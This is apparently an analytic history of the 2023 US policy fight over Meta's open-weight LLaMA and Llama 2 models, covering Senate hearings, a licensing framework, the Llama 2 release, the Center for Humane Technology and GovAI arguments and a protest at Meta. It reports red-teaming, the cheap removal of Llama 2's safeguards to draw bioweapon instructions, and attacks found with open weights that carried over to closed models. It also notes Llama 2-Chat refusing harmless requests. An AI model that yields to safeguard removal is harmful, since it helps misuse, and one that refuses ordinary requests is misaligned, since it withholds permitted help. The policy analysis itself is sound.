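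The senators were also aware of the risk of regulatory capture. Marcus warned that rules might impose "so much burden that only the big players can do it". Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies meant to regulate them, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that rules could "enable the big guys to get bigger", but he was friendly to Altman and said he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part in making rules. Marcus pressed OpenAI harder, complaining that nobody outside the company knew what had gone into GPT-4. When the senators cited OpenAI's documentation as an example to Meta, they did not repeat that complaint.

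### An older quarrel

Both senators had reasons to distrust Meta that were unrelated to OpenAI. In August 2021, Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Marsha Blackburn, asked Meta, then called Facebook, whether its own research had ever found that its products could harm the mental health of children and teenagers. The company replied that it knew of no consensus about how much screen time was too much. The following month, a whistleblower gave Congress internal documents in which the company's researchers described teenagers who felt addicted to Instagram and had little control over how it made them feel.

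Blumenthal, Hawley, Blackburn and three other senators retold this history in a letter to Zuckerberg in November 2023, after a second whistleblower had testified to the same subcommittee. The Office of Senator Dick Durbin published the text in *Durbin, Blumenthal, Bipartisan Group of Senators Demand Documents from Mark Zuckerberg* (2023). The senators accused Meta of having "stonewalled" Congress and hidden what it knew. The letter came five months after the one about LLaMA, but most of the events it describes happened before the LLaMA letter. In both letters, the senators portray a company that knew or should have known about a danger, released its product anyway and told the public too little.

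Social media also shaped how the senators thought about AI. Blumenthal opened the May hearing by saying that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and must not do so again. Hawley asked about the personal data that Google, Meta and others collected, and said that the committee had discussed it with them "over many a year". The same concern appears in the LLaMA letter's two questions about user data and its reminder that Meta was under a consent decree, a binding settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. John Eggerton, who covered Washington for the television trade press, wrote in *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern* that nothing united the two parties like a big technology company, and that Meta was one of the biggest.

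The hearing explains the timing, since the leak had been in the news in March but the senators wrote only after their subcommittee had taken up AI. It also explains the comparisons with OpenAI, which had just described its safety testing to them under oath. The older quarrel explains why they chose Meta and why their tone was suspicious. Neither explanation requires OpenAI to have asked for anything, and there is no public evidence that it did. Private meetings leave few traces, so the direction version could still be true, but it isn't needed to explain anything known about the letter. The network version has slightly more evidence behind it, because a fellow in Blumenthal's office received funding that came from Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety work.

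### Objections from open-source developers and researchers

People who worked on open-source AI reacted quickly and mostly with hostility. Three of the five experts VentureBeat interviewed suspected commercial motives. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, which makes tools for AI developers, said he did not want to feed conspiracy theories but that it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Microsoft was "running scared" and acting through OpenAI, in which it had invested heavily. He compared this to the late 1990s, when Microsoft saw the free operating system Linux as a threat to Windows and publicly attacked open-source software.

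Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argued that open source is "an easy target" for both politicians, who dislike it because it is hard to control, and companies that sell software, which sometimes wish it would go away. Thierer did not allege any coordination. Thierer's account resembles the alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, and it is the most convincing of the three because it requires no secret arrangement. Falcon and Weber offered only the timing and an old precedent as evidence.

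Thierer also objected that the letter carried an unspoken "or else" without proposing a rule that Meta could contest. If lawmakers put the same pressure on the websites that host open models, they could restrict open source without passing a law. That risk is real in principle, but Meta ignored the threat, if it was one, with no visible consequences.

Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, and he wanted rules for everyone who built or used large models. But LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and not dramatically larger than open ones such as EleutherAI's, which had 20 billion weights. He therefore did not consider the release "an unacceptable risk", and he thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. The senators did not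 address this question of marginal risk in their letter. They showed that people could misuse LLaMA, but not that people could do much more with it than with the models they already had.

Manning and Falcon also pointed out that an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had just released a 40-billion-weight model that they considered better than LLaMA. Manning concluded that language models would have spread much the same without Meta. Falcon asked what the senators were going to do, "Tell the UAE they can't make the model public?" Foreign releases are a serious difficulty for any purely American rule. But LLaMA had been circulating for almost three months by then, and programmers had learned much of what they knew about running and adapting such models from it.

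Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was helping to build an open copy of LLaMA's training data, called the senators' worries "typical straw-man concerns". Prakash had helped to create a widely used spam filter and was confident that spammers would not use LLaMA, because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. Evidence that Lin and colleagues later collected supports his prediction for 2023. Prakash also compared language models to programming languages, which no government restricts even though people use them to write malicious programs. This comparison is weaker because a programming language doesn't help a criminal who cannot program, while the worry about capable models is that they supply the skill.

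Prakash feared that the panic would hand the technology to a few companies that had "proactively shaped the debate". Together and Lightning AI both stood to gain from open models, so these critics had commercial interests, as OpenAI did in licensing. Those interests do not refute the arguments on either side.

### The hearing of July 2023

In May Blumenthal was unsure about creating a new agency. He said that one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and that the companies would "run circles around" any regulator without enough money and scientific expertise. By 25 July, when the subcommittee held another hearing, he had decided that some kind of agency was necessary. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record, shows him listing the rules on which he saw the parties starting to agree. They began with licences for companies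 engaged in high-risk AI development and included testing by independent bodies.

Meta had published Llama 2 a week earlier. The witness who most clearly called for an end to such releases was Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who did not represent a closed lab. Answering a question about elections, he explained that training a large model cost about a hundred million dollars, but fine-tuning one that a company had made public, for instance to behave like an internet troll, cost very little. When Blumenthal invited solutions, Bengio said that one immediate fix was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He thought governments could achieve this because very few companies could make them. This was a more direct criticism of open weights than anything Altman had said in May.

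Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI might within two or three years help many more people carry out large biological attacks, and that new models should have to pass safety tests before any public release. He did not ask for a ban on open weights in his opening statement, but his proposals would have affected them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted the power to recall systems that broke the rules. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but a recall of open weights would remove them only from the official download page, as Meta had discovered in March.

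Hawley showed little sign of protecting closed labs when he questioned Amodei. He began by asking how much of Anthropic Google owned, and Amodei agreed that reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10% sounded broadly correct. Hawley noted that Microsoft reportedly owned almost half of OpenAI. He also attacked OpenAI over a newspaper report that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. He called control of AI by a handful of companies and governments "a huge, huge problem". *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, lists the role of big technology companies in smaller AI firms first among the topics he raised.

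Both senators again brought up regulatory capture. Blumenthal said that in many instances "agencies become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and that AI was too important to let this happen. As a remedy, he proposed a private right of action, which would let people harmed by a company sue it without waiting for a regulator. Hawley had proposed the same thing in May. The two senators had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

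### The licensing framework

In early September the two senators published an outline for a law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts as licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections and hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

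Industry helped shape the framework, and Blumenthal said so publicly. In *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023), he said that "top industry executives and leading experts will help us shape legislation". Two days after the hearing on 12 September, he told supporters in an email, *A new framework for regulating AI* (Blumenthal, 2023), that the framework had been developed in consultation with such people. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, testified in favour of it. In his written evidence, excerpted in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called it "a strong and positive step". He liked it partly because it did not try to settle every question, according to *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*, a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

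The choice of witnesses matters more than the endorsement. Of the nine witnesses at the May, July and September hearings, five came from companies (OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia) and four were academics. None came from Meta, or from a group such as EleutherAI that was known mainly for publishing weights. The senators heard at length from companies that sold access to closed models, and from critics of those companies, but not from the people whose releases a licence might prevent. This resembles the way *Law Proofing the Future* says expert advice can lead to regulatory capture. The academics significantly weaken the comparison, since at least Bengio, Russell and Marcus wanted strict rules and none of them spoke for a closed lab.

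### What a licence would have required of open-weight developers

The framework covered companies that developed "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). It did not single out open-weight models, either to restrict or to exempt them. Under that wording, the first LLaMA might not have needed a licence, because it was well short of GPT-4, but an open model that matched GPT-4 clearly would have. The senators did not say whether a small company that downloaded and fine-tuned such a model would count as developing one.

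The burden would also have depended on what a licence required. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), describes a duty to register with the oversight body, which sounds like paperwork. DailyAI describes a licence that a company would need before developing a model, so the government could refuse. Developers would have had to manage risks and comply with audits, according to *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, adds that the body could have audited companies while they were still applying for a licence. Meta could easily have paid for all of this, but a university laboratory or a group of volunteers might not have been able to.

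Two other parts of the framework could have been a bigger problem for Meta than the licence. The first was the private right of action. OpenAI can watch for harmful uses of its models and stop them, which limits the number of people with a reason to sue. A company that has published its weights cannot do this, so its legal risk would have depended on whether courts blamed the developer or the person who misused the model. The second was the plan to use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of AI technology to adversary nations. A company can refuse to sell API access to customers in China, but weights on a public website are available in every country. If Congress had counted publication as a transfer, the rule would have come close to banning open release for any model it covered.

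This is the best support in the senators' record for the charge that their proposals would have had the effect of regulatory capture. Closed labs would also have needed licences and faced lawsuits, and the senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that needed a licence. But a closed lab could have complied and kept its business, while an open-weight developer might have had to change how it released models. The senators could answer that this difference came from the technology, because a company that can monitor and correct its model is easier to hold to account.

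The size of the difference would have depended on details that the senators never settled. CSET noted that Congress would still have to define the key elements of a licensing system. The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that wanted strict regulation, endorsed the framework in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* and likewise called for specific criteria in the text of a bill. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal said at the September hearing, in remarks his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He said the only question was "how soon and what". A year later Congress had not enacted the framework, and the senators went on to write other AI bills.

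## Llama 2 and the nonprofits' case against release, July to September 2023

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta published Llama 2. It was stronger than LLaMA, and Meta had done much more safety work on it. Meta had tried to limit LLaMA to approved researchers, but it dropped that requirement for Llama 2.

### The models and their safety training

Llama 2 came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The largest scored 68.9% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 63.4% for the largest LLaMA (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). That was close to the 70.0% of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT, but far below GPT-4's 86.4%. Llama 2 was weaker at programming, solving about 30% of the problems in one standard test, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

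Meta published two versions of Llama 2 at each size. The base version only continued text, as LLaMA did. Llama 2-Chat could hold a conversation, and Meta gave it safety training. People compared the model's answers, and Meta used their judgements to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It then adjusted Llama 2-Chat to score higher. When Meta's staff asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version wrote a plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery, while the final version refused.

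Meta also had more than 350 people attack the models with prompts, a practice called red-teaming. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation. At first, each tester found on average 1.8 prompts an hour that drew an unacceptable answer from the smallest model, but this fell to 0.45 after several rounds of testing and retraining. Some testers checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues call the findings "marginal" and write that Meta mitigated them, but they do not explain there what the testers tried or how the models responded.

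### How far Llama 2 answered the senators

Meta dealt with several of the senators' complaints. Unlike LLaMA, Llama 2-Chat refused requests like the fraudulent begging note in their letter, though it sometimes also refused harmless requests that contained words such as "bomb". The senators had seen little sign of a risk assessment for LLaMA, and Meta published a long account of its testing of Llama 2. They had also asked about users' personal data, and Touvron and colleagues wrote that the training text included nothing from Meta's products or services. Meta held back a fourth size, with 34 billion weights, because it had not had time to red-team that model sufficiently, which suggests that it treated testing as a condition of release, at least to some extent.

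Meta did not address the senators' main complaint, which was about control. Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) had asked how Meta was changing its practices in light of LLaMA's "unrestrained availability". Meta in effect responded by making the next model, Llama 2, available to almost everyone from the start. People could use it through cloud services that offered content filters, but they could also download it and run it without the filters. The senators had also asked how many requests for the first LLaMA Meta had approved, but Meta (2023) disclosed only that it had received more than 100,000.

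The base models made the safety training even easier to avoid. Meta had trained only the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, so anyone who wanted a model that would not refuse them could start with a base model, though it was more awkward to use. Touvron and colleagues advised users of the base models to be "particularly cautious", but this would not have deterred anyone with bad intentions.

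### The licence and Microsoft's part in the release

Businesses could use Llama 2 free of charge, apart from the few with more than 700 million monthly users. Those companies needed Meta's permission, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. The licence counted users in June 2023, the calendar month before the release, so a start-up that reached 700 million users later would not have needed permission.

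The licence also barred people from using Llama 2 or its output to improve other language models, a restriction much like OpenAI's. Meta was open mainly where this did not help its rivals, so its arguments for publishing weights deserve the same scepticism as a closed lab's arguments against publishing them.

The release also weakened a theory Steven Weber had suggested in June, that Microsoft was afraid of open models and was pressuring Meta through OpenAI. In July, Meta named Microsoft its preferred partner for Llama 2, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the partnership on stage. Microsoft could make money from open models too, by renting out computers to run them.

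### The exchange at the Senate forum

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, brought together more than 20 technology executives, civil rights advocates and others for a private discussion of AI. More than two-thirds of senators attended. Each speaker had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Zuckerberg talked about open and closed models, according to an attendee who spoke to Fortune (2023).

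Tristan Harris represented the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for criticising social media. He told the meeting that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Washington Post reported the exchange in an article carried by the Press Herald, citing two people familiar with the meeting for Zuckerberg's reply. Harris said in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" Meta declined to comment. Five days after the meeting, Harris and a colleague talked about his having criticised the model in front of Zuckerberg in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023).

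Other accounts agree on the outline but differ on the details. Two senators who were present said that Zuckerberg had mentioned YouTube as a place to find such instructions. Harris reportedly answered that such guides did not appear there, and that Llama 2 gave more detail in any case. One of the senators remembered the exchange as a rare moment that caught people's attention. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* reports that Zuckerberg found the information through a Google search while the room laughed. This version is less reliable because it retells a later Politico story.

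Nobody at the forum had much chance to test either man's claim, because individual senators could not ask questions during the morning session. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained about this to reporters. Josh Hawley called the event "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). The guests included Altman and Google's chief executive as well as Zuckerberg, so Hawley was again attacking both sides of the argument about open weights.

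Other outside researchers also removed Llama 2's safeguards at low cost. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the computing needed to train the largest Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. News reports do not specify which version Harris's team used, but if it was the largest, Meta spent roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times as much on that computing as the $800 the team spent. Because the safeguards cost so little to remove, safety training could discourage only casual misuse.

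### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg (2023) defended open models more fully in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* than in his reply to Harris. He thought that American companies should set the standard for open models, and warned that the next leading model came from Abu Dhabi. He said that open-source software was generally safer because more people could look for flaws, and that open models gave smaller businesses a fairer chance. He also pointed to Meta's safeguards, including filters that cloud companies could add to the systems that "most people will actually use". The filters were a reasonable answer to everyday misuse, but Harris worried about a few determined people, who would not choose a filtered version.

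Zuckerberg said Meta were "not zealots" about openness and would reconsider if their systems came close to superintelligence. Altman told reporters the same day that some open-source models were "totally fine" and "great", but that companies might not want to release some future ones. Engadget's *AI tech leaders make all the right noises* cites a Bloomberg report that Altman, Zuckerberg and Bill Gates differed on the risks of open-source AI. In public, though, Altman and Zuckerberg both accepted that some models were safe to release and others might not be.

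Harris was harsher than Altman because he objected to a model that Meta had already released. This does not rule out the version of the capture charge in which labs directed the nonprofits, since a lab might prefer an outsider to make the stronger attack. But there is no public evidence of this, and the Center had been criticising technology companies for years. Its podcast discussion evidently covered OpenAI's models too, since the podcast page carries a correction about how good GPT-3 and GPT-4 were at finding security flaws in code.

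### Whether Llama 2 added risk beyond a web search

Harris's demonstration was good evidence that Meta could not keep its safeguards in place, but weak evidence that Llama 2 was dangerous. Language models often invent details, so instructions that look alarming may be useless. None of the news reports mentions an expert checking what the model wrote.

Zuckerberg's reply was incomplete too. Someone who wants dangerous information still has to find it online, decide which sources to trust and work out why a step failed. A capable model could help with all of this even if it provided no secret information. The reply also seems inconsistent with Meta's own precautions. Touvron and colleagues wrote that Meta had tuned the models to avoid topics such as bioterrorism and tried to "diminish any capabilities" they might offer for it. Meta had little safety reason to do this if the information was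 harmless because it was already online, though it may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

A better test would compare people who have only a search engine with people who also have the model. Anthropic had asked biosecurity experts to test Claude extensively. According to Seger and colleagues, it concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with internet access alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It called these effects "likely small today" but expected them to become serious in two to three years. Amodei had told the Senate in July that existing tools could fill in some of the steps towards a biological weapon, but only incompletely and unreliably. Anthropic had a commercial interest in exaggerating the danger of open models, so its admission that the effect was still small is more convincing than its forecast.

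Llama 2 was well behind the best closed models, so it probably added little to a web search for someone planning a biological attack in 2023. The evidence is thin, and Meta might have settled the matter if it had published its "marginal" findings in detail. Fraud and sexual chatbots are different because they need a constant supply of new text, which a search engine does not provide.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI's argument

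Seger and colleagues made a more careful case against open release in a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit. The paper had more than 20 authors from universities, think tanks and other nonprofits. None listed a closed lab as an affiliation, and not all endorsed every claim. Protesters handed out one of the centre's papers outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September.

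They did not ask Meta to withdraw Llama 2. They thought that open release had done much more good than harm so far, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, such as helping people to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They were concerned about "highly capable" models, which they defined as those that perform well across a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a human or better. They thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could cause extreme harm, and argued that some of those models should stay closed, at least at first.

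They listed propaganda, surveillance, scams, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons as possible misuses. They pointed out that people could misuse closed models too, but thought open release would make misuse easier. They also worried about honest mistakes, because every product that other companies build on a model may inherit its biases or security flaws.

Advocates of openness often argue that letting everyone inspect a system helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues accepted this for most software, because attackers would probably find a flaw anyway, programmers can usually fix it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix. They doubted that it would hold for advanced AI. Developers do not fully understand how their models work, so they often cannot find the source of a problem, and many fixes are only partial. Users also have less reason to install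 them, because a safety update may remove a capability they want, whereas a software update usually protects them. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative because the balance would vary from model to model and better defences might appear.

This is the strongest part of their case, because it explains why the good record of open-source software may not carry over to AI. It is less clear when a model becomes too dangerous to publish. A model could match people at many tasks without helping anyone make a weapon, and Seger and colleagues noted that some much narrower systems could also be dangerous. They wanted companies to decide case by case, using risk assessments that covered what a model could do after someone else had fine-tuned it. By that standard, Meta needed not only to attack Llama 2-Chat with prompts but also to test what it could do with its safeguards removed, which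 was roughly what Harris's team had tried.

### Alternatives to publishing the weights

Seger and colleagues took the benefits of openness seriously, including outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI. They looked for other ways to provide these benefits.

To allow outside scrutiny, they suggested that companies give trusted auditors special access, release models in stages behind an API, and pay members of the public who report safety failures. They admitted that these methods had weaknesses. OpenAI had tried such payments on a small scale and received more than 1,500 submissions, but these revealed few problems that its own testers had missed. A company that released its model in stages might lose customers to a less careful competitor. Companies could also choose friendly auditors.

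Seger and colleagues thought open weights helped progress most when people were adapting a model to new uses, such as teaching languages. They thought open weights helped less with building the most advanced models, because few outsiders could afford the computing. Safety research was in between, because researchers can test a model's behaviour through an API but need almost complete access to study its inner workings. They proposed "research APIs" with more generous permissions for approved researchers, or downloads for a few vetted groups. They recognised that downloads could leak, and cited LLaMA as an example.

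They recommended democratic oversight of decisions about AI as a way to spread control, but this was a much less concrete benefit than a free model. A small company that downloads Llama 2 can use it immediately and keep using it, whatever Meta later decides. With most of the alternatives, outsiders would still depend on the developer's permission or on a regulator that did not yet exist.

Seger and colleagues therefore wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high, through liability, licensing or fines. Altman had also asked for licensing, so the effect version of the capture charge applies here, as it does to the senators' framework. The direction version fits less well, because Seger and colleagues suggested mandatory audits for large and potentially dangerous models, including closed ones, and wanted auditors to publish their reports or share them with a government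 body. A writer trying to protect OpenAI or Anthropic would have had little reason to propose this, although large companies could afford the audits more easily than small ones.

### Nonprofits that defended open models

Other nonprofits thought secrecy was the greater danger. Blumenthal and Hawley had not called any of them as witnesses, but Schumer invited Stella Biderman of EleutherAI to his second forum, in October. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she asked for more funding for open research and warned of the "perils" of a continuing trend towards "secrecy and privatization". She had also commented on the paper by Seger and colleagues, so the two sides were in contact.

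Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, wrote to another forum that without access to every part of a model, researchers were "operating in the dark". Llama 2 met this standard only in part, because Meta published the weights but not the training data. Seger and colleagues agreed that poor access often held safety research back, but argued that methods for studying a model's inner workings were not yet good enough for the largest models. Publishing those models would therefore not help this research much for now. Researchers still needed reasonably strong models, such as Llama 2, to improve their methods.

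Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* conceded that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities" but said the same was true of proprietary technology. It argued that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous", and called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm. Seger and colleagues did not hold that view, but they wanted to restrict some future models, and their distinction between software and AI directly challenged the statement's claim about scrutiny.

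That summer, researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model to find weaknesses that also affected GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The result supports both sides. Mozilla could say that outsiders had exposed a fault in closed models that their makers needed to fix. Seger and colleagues used the result to argue that publishing one model could make others less safe.

Mozilla had interests of its own. Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, described it to senators as both a nonprofit foundation and a technology company. But Mozilla did not own Llama 2 and had long supported open-source software, so dismissing its case as Meta's lobbying would be as unfair as dismissing Harris's case as OpenAI's. By December, Schumer (2023) was sympathetic to Mozilla's view of safety, saying in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* that competition among open-source developers could help improve safety controls,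 but only if the leading companies took a more modular approach.

The two groups of nonprofits also disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024). Mozilla also planned to challenge claims about "unknown unknown" security risks, meaning dangers nobody has identified. Seger and colleagues relied partly on such risks, because users sometimes discover a model's abilities months after its release. Mozilla was right to be wary, since the possibility of an unknown danger could justify withholding any model. But a danger discovered late would be harder to contain in Llama 2 than in a closed model.

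## The protest outside Meta's San Francisco office, 29 September 2023

Sixteen days after Zuckerberg defended open models to senators in Washington, about 25 people gathered outside a Meta office in San Francisco to ask the company to stop publishing its model weights. The organiser, Holly Elmore, had a doctorate in evolutionary biology and had worked for the think tank Rethink Priorities. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said she had taken up AI only in April 2023, when polls showed wide public support for regulating it. She wanted an indefinite, worldwide pause in the development of more advanced AI, but her request to Meta was much narrower.

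### What the protesters asked for

Elmore announced the protest on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often rank AI among the greatest dangers. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) demanded that Meta stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights, take the risks of AI seriously and take responsibility for harm that its AI caused. Only the first demand was precise enough for an outsider to tell whether Meta had complied. She called the proliferation irreversible because nobody can recall published weights. Asking Meta to withdraw Llama 2 would therefore have achieved little, and she wanted the company to change course before it released more advanced models.

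In the press release, printed in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore contrasted Meta with "other top AI labs", which did not plan to keep publishing their weights. The senators had also compared Meta unfavorably with closed labs. But Elmore wanted governments to regulate AI like medicines and aircraft, requiring companies to make it safe before release. That would have been a serious burden for OpenAI too, since it could not have sold a new model until the model passed the safety checks.

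The press release also pointed out that the base version of Llama 2 had no safety training. Elmore had not known this when she announced the protest. She had argued that people could strip out Llama 2's safeguards, until a reader told her that they did not need to. The gap was awkward for someone leading a protest about this model, but correcting it made her case stronger.

The press release listed phishing, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals and biological attacks as things researchers said language models could help with. Peter Park, an MIT researcher who directed StakeOut.AI, added that people were already using widely released models to make non-consensual pornography, hateful content and graphic violence. Park's examples were closer to what people had done with LLaMA.

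### The argument over the word "unsafe"

Elmore began the announcement by claiming that Meta's leading models were "fundamentally unsafe". Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected in the comments. He thought that current models were far less dangerous than the ones that worried most people in AI safety, and that the protest should be about Meta's policy of publishing weights and what future models might do. Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of how people could use them, and that later releases would be more so.

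Ngo was not satisfied, and said he expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm "by a significant margin". He thought that if campaigners called them unsafe and nothing terrible happened, people would in five or ten years hold those false alarms against anyone proposing rules for models that were dangerous. He also thought it misleading to use one word for two very different levels of danger, since a campaigner could make the alarming claim and defend only the mild one.

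Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, defended Elmore. In his experience, protests with vague messages had helped win quite detailed policies, because the public mostly notices that a company is doing something bad. He argued that precision matters later, when someone drafts a law. Another commenter doubted that any social movement had ever been careful about its claims, and guessed that exaggeration had helped climate campaigners.

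Johnston was probably right about people walking past, but Elmore also wanted to persuade Meta's employees, who would notice a weak claim about their own product. As far as is known, LLaMA also played little part in crime in 2023, which supports Ngo. Elmore did not concede the point in the thread, but her wording moved closer to his. The announcement had called the models themselves fundamentally unsafe, while the headline of the press release said this of "sharing model weights".

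The exchange is also weak evidence against the capture charge. Ngo, an OpenAI researcher, publicly told the activists that Llama was doing more good than harm, which would be odd if OpenAI had wanted them to attack it, though he was one employee giving his own opinion.

Some people who agreed with Ngo about current models planned to attend anyway. Matthew Barnett did not consider Llama dangerous and was "vaguely against" trying to stop AI development at that point. But he thought Meta would eventually give terrorists a useful tool if it kept publishing its models, and he wanted to challenge the idea that a company makes a model safe by making its original weights safe.

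### The complaint about open source

An early version of the announcement also told Meta to stop "free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community", and cited the Open Source Initiative's view that Llama had never been open source. Ngo called this "the exact opposite of the other objections", because the protesters were accusing Meta of being both too open and not open enough. Elmore answered that people trusted the term "open source" because of the history of open-source software. He added that Meta's licence was arguably anti-competitive, which undermined the company's claim to be just sharing tools.

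Ben West, another commenter, argued that if Meta won goodwill by falsely claiming to cure cancer, people could fairly object even if they did not want Meta to work on cancer. Steven Byrnes replied that Meta might then give in and really start curing cancer, and onlookers would be baffled if the protesters came back the next week to complain that this was worse. West found this persuasive. The complaint about the label was accurate, but Meta could have met it by loosening its licence, which the protesters would have strongly opposed. Two days before the protest, Elmore announced that she had removed the point because it was too confusing.

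### Whether Meta was the wrong target

A commenter using the name Prometheus, who shared the protesters' fears, thought Elmore had picked the wrong company. Prometheus wrote that three of the four major AI companies, all except Meta, were trying to build godlike machines as fast as possible. In Prometheus's view, those three behaved recklessly despite their talk of safety, and Meta dismissed safety but lagged behind. Prometheus suspected that effective altruists disliked Meta more because the other companies had hired their people and used their resources. This is essentially a charge that those companies had captured the movement through its network.

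One reader of the announcement warned that a protest against Meta would make the developers of more advanced models look better by comparison. Elmore replied that the public favoured regulation and that other AI companies also considered it irresponsible to share weights. The second point was a poor argument, because those companies stood to gain from that view. Another reader listed the benefits of open weights and included the income that OpenAI and Google would lose to free models, presumably because less money would slow them down. Elmore replied that these were good points, but that it mattered more that Meta would apply the same policy to more powerful models.

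Prometheus worried about who would build a dangerous machine first, which made Meta the least urgent case. For Elmore, Meta was the worst offender because she worried about mistakes that a company could not undo. That also gave her a reason to act while Meta was behind, since changing its policy would do little good after it had published a dangerous model.

Linch, who worked in grantmaking and planned to attend, suspected the opposite bias. Linch wrote that some of the money supporting effective altruists probably came indirectly from Meta, and that joining the protest was a way to counteract any influence this had.

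### The day itself

The protest began at 4 p.m. on a Friday so that protesters could speak to employees on their way home. Elmore described her plan as "peaceful and conversational". Nobody in the thread seemed to know whether any AI researchers worked in the building. Byrnes recalled that when a group protested outside a firm where he worked, management suggested that staff leave by a side door, and he did.

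The protesters gave Meta employees copies of a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. An employee of Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, later approved of the handout because it might start some productive thinking inside Meta, but was unsure what to make of Elmore's campaign as a whole. One banner at the protest read "Don't open source doomsday", and Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, carried a sign that said "Careful Now".

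The protest was small, as people had expected. One commenter on *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation* thought that even a dozen people would be enough if journalists came, because Wired and the Guardian had covered earlier protests that drew fewer than ten. Elmore, who was raising money online to pay for her work, put the cost at around $2,000, not counting her salary. When she called such events cheap, an attendee of her next protest objected that she was ignoring participants' time, which for many of them was worth over $100 an hour.

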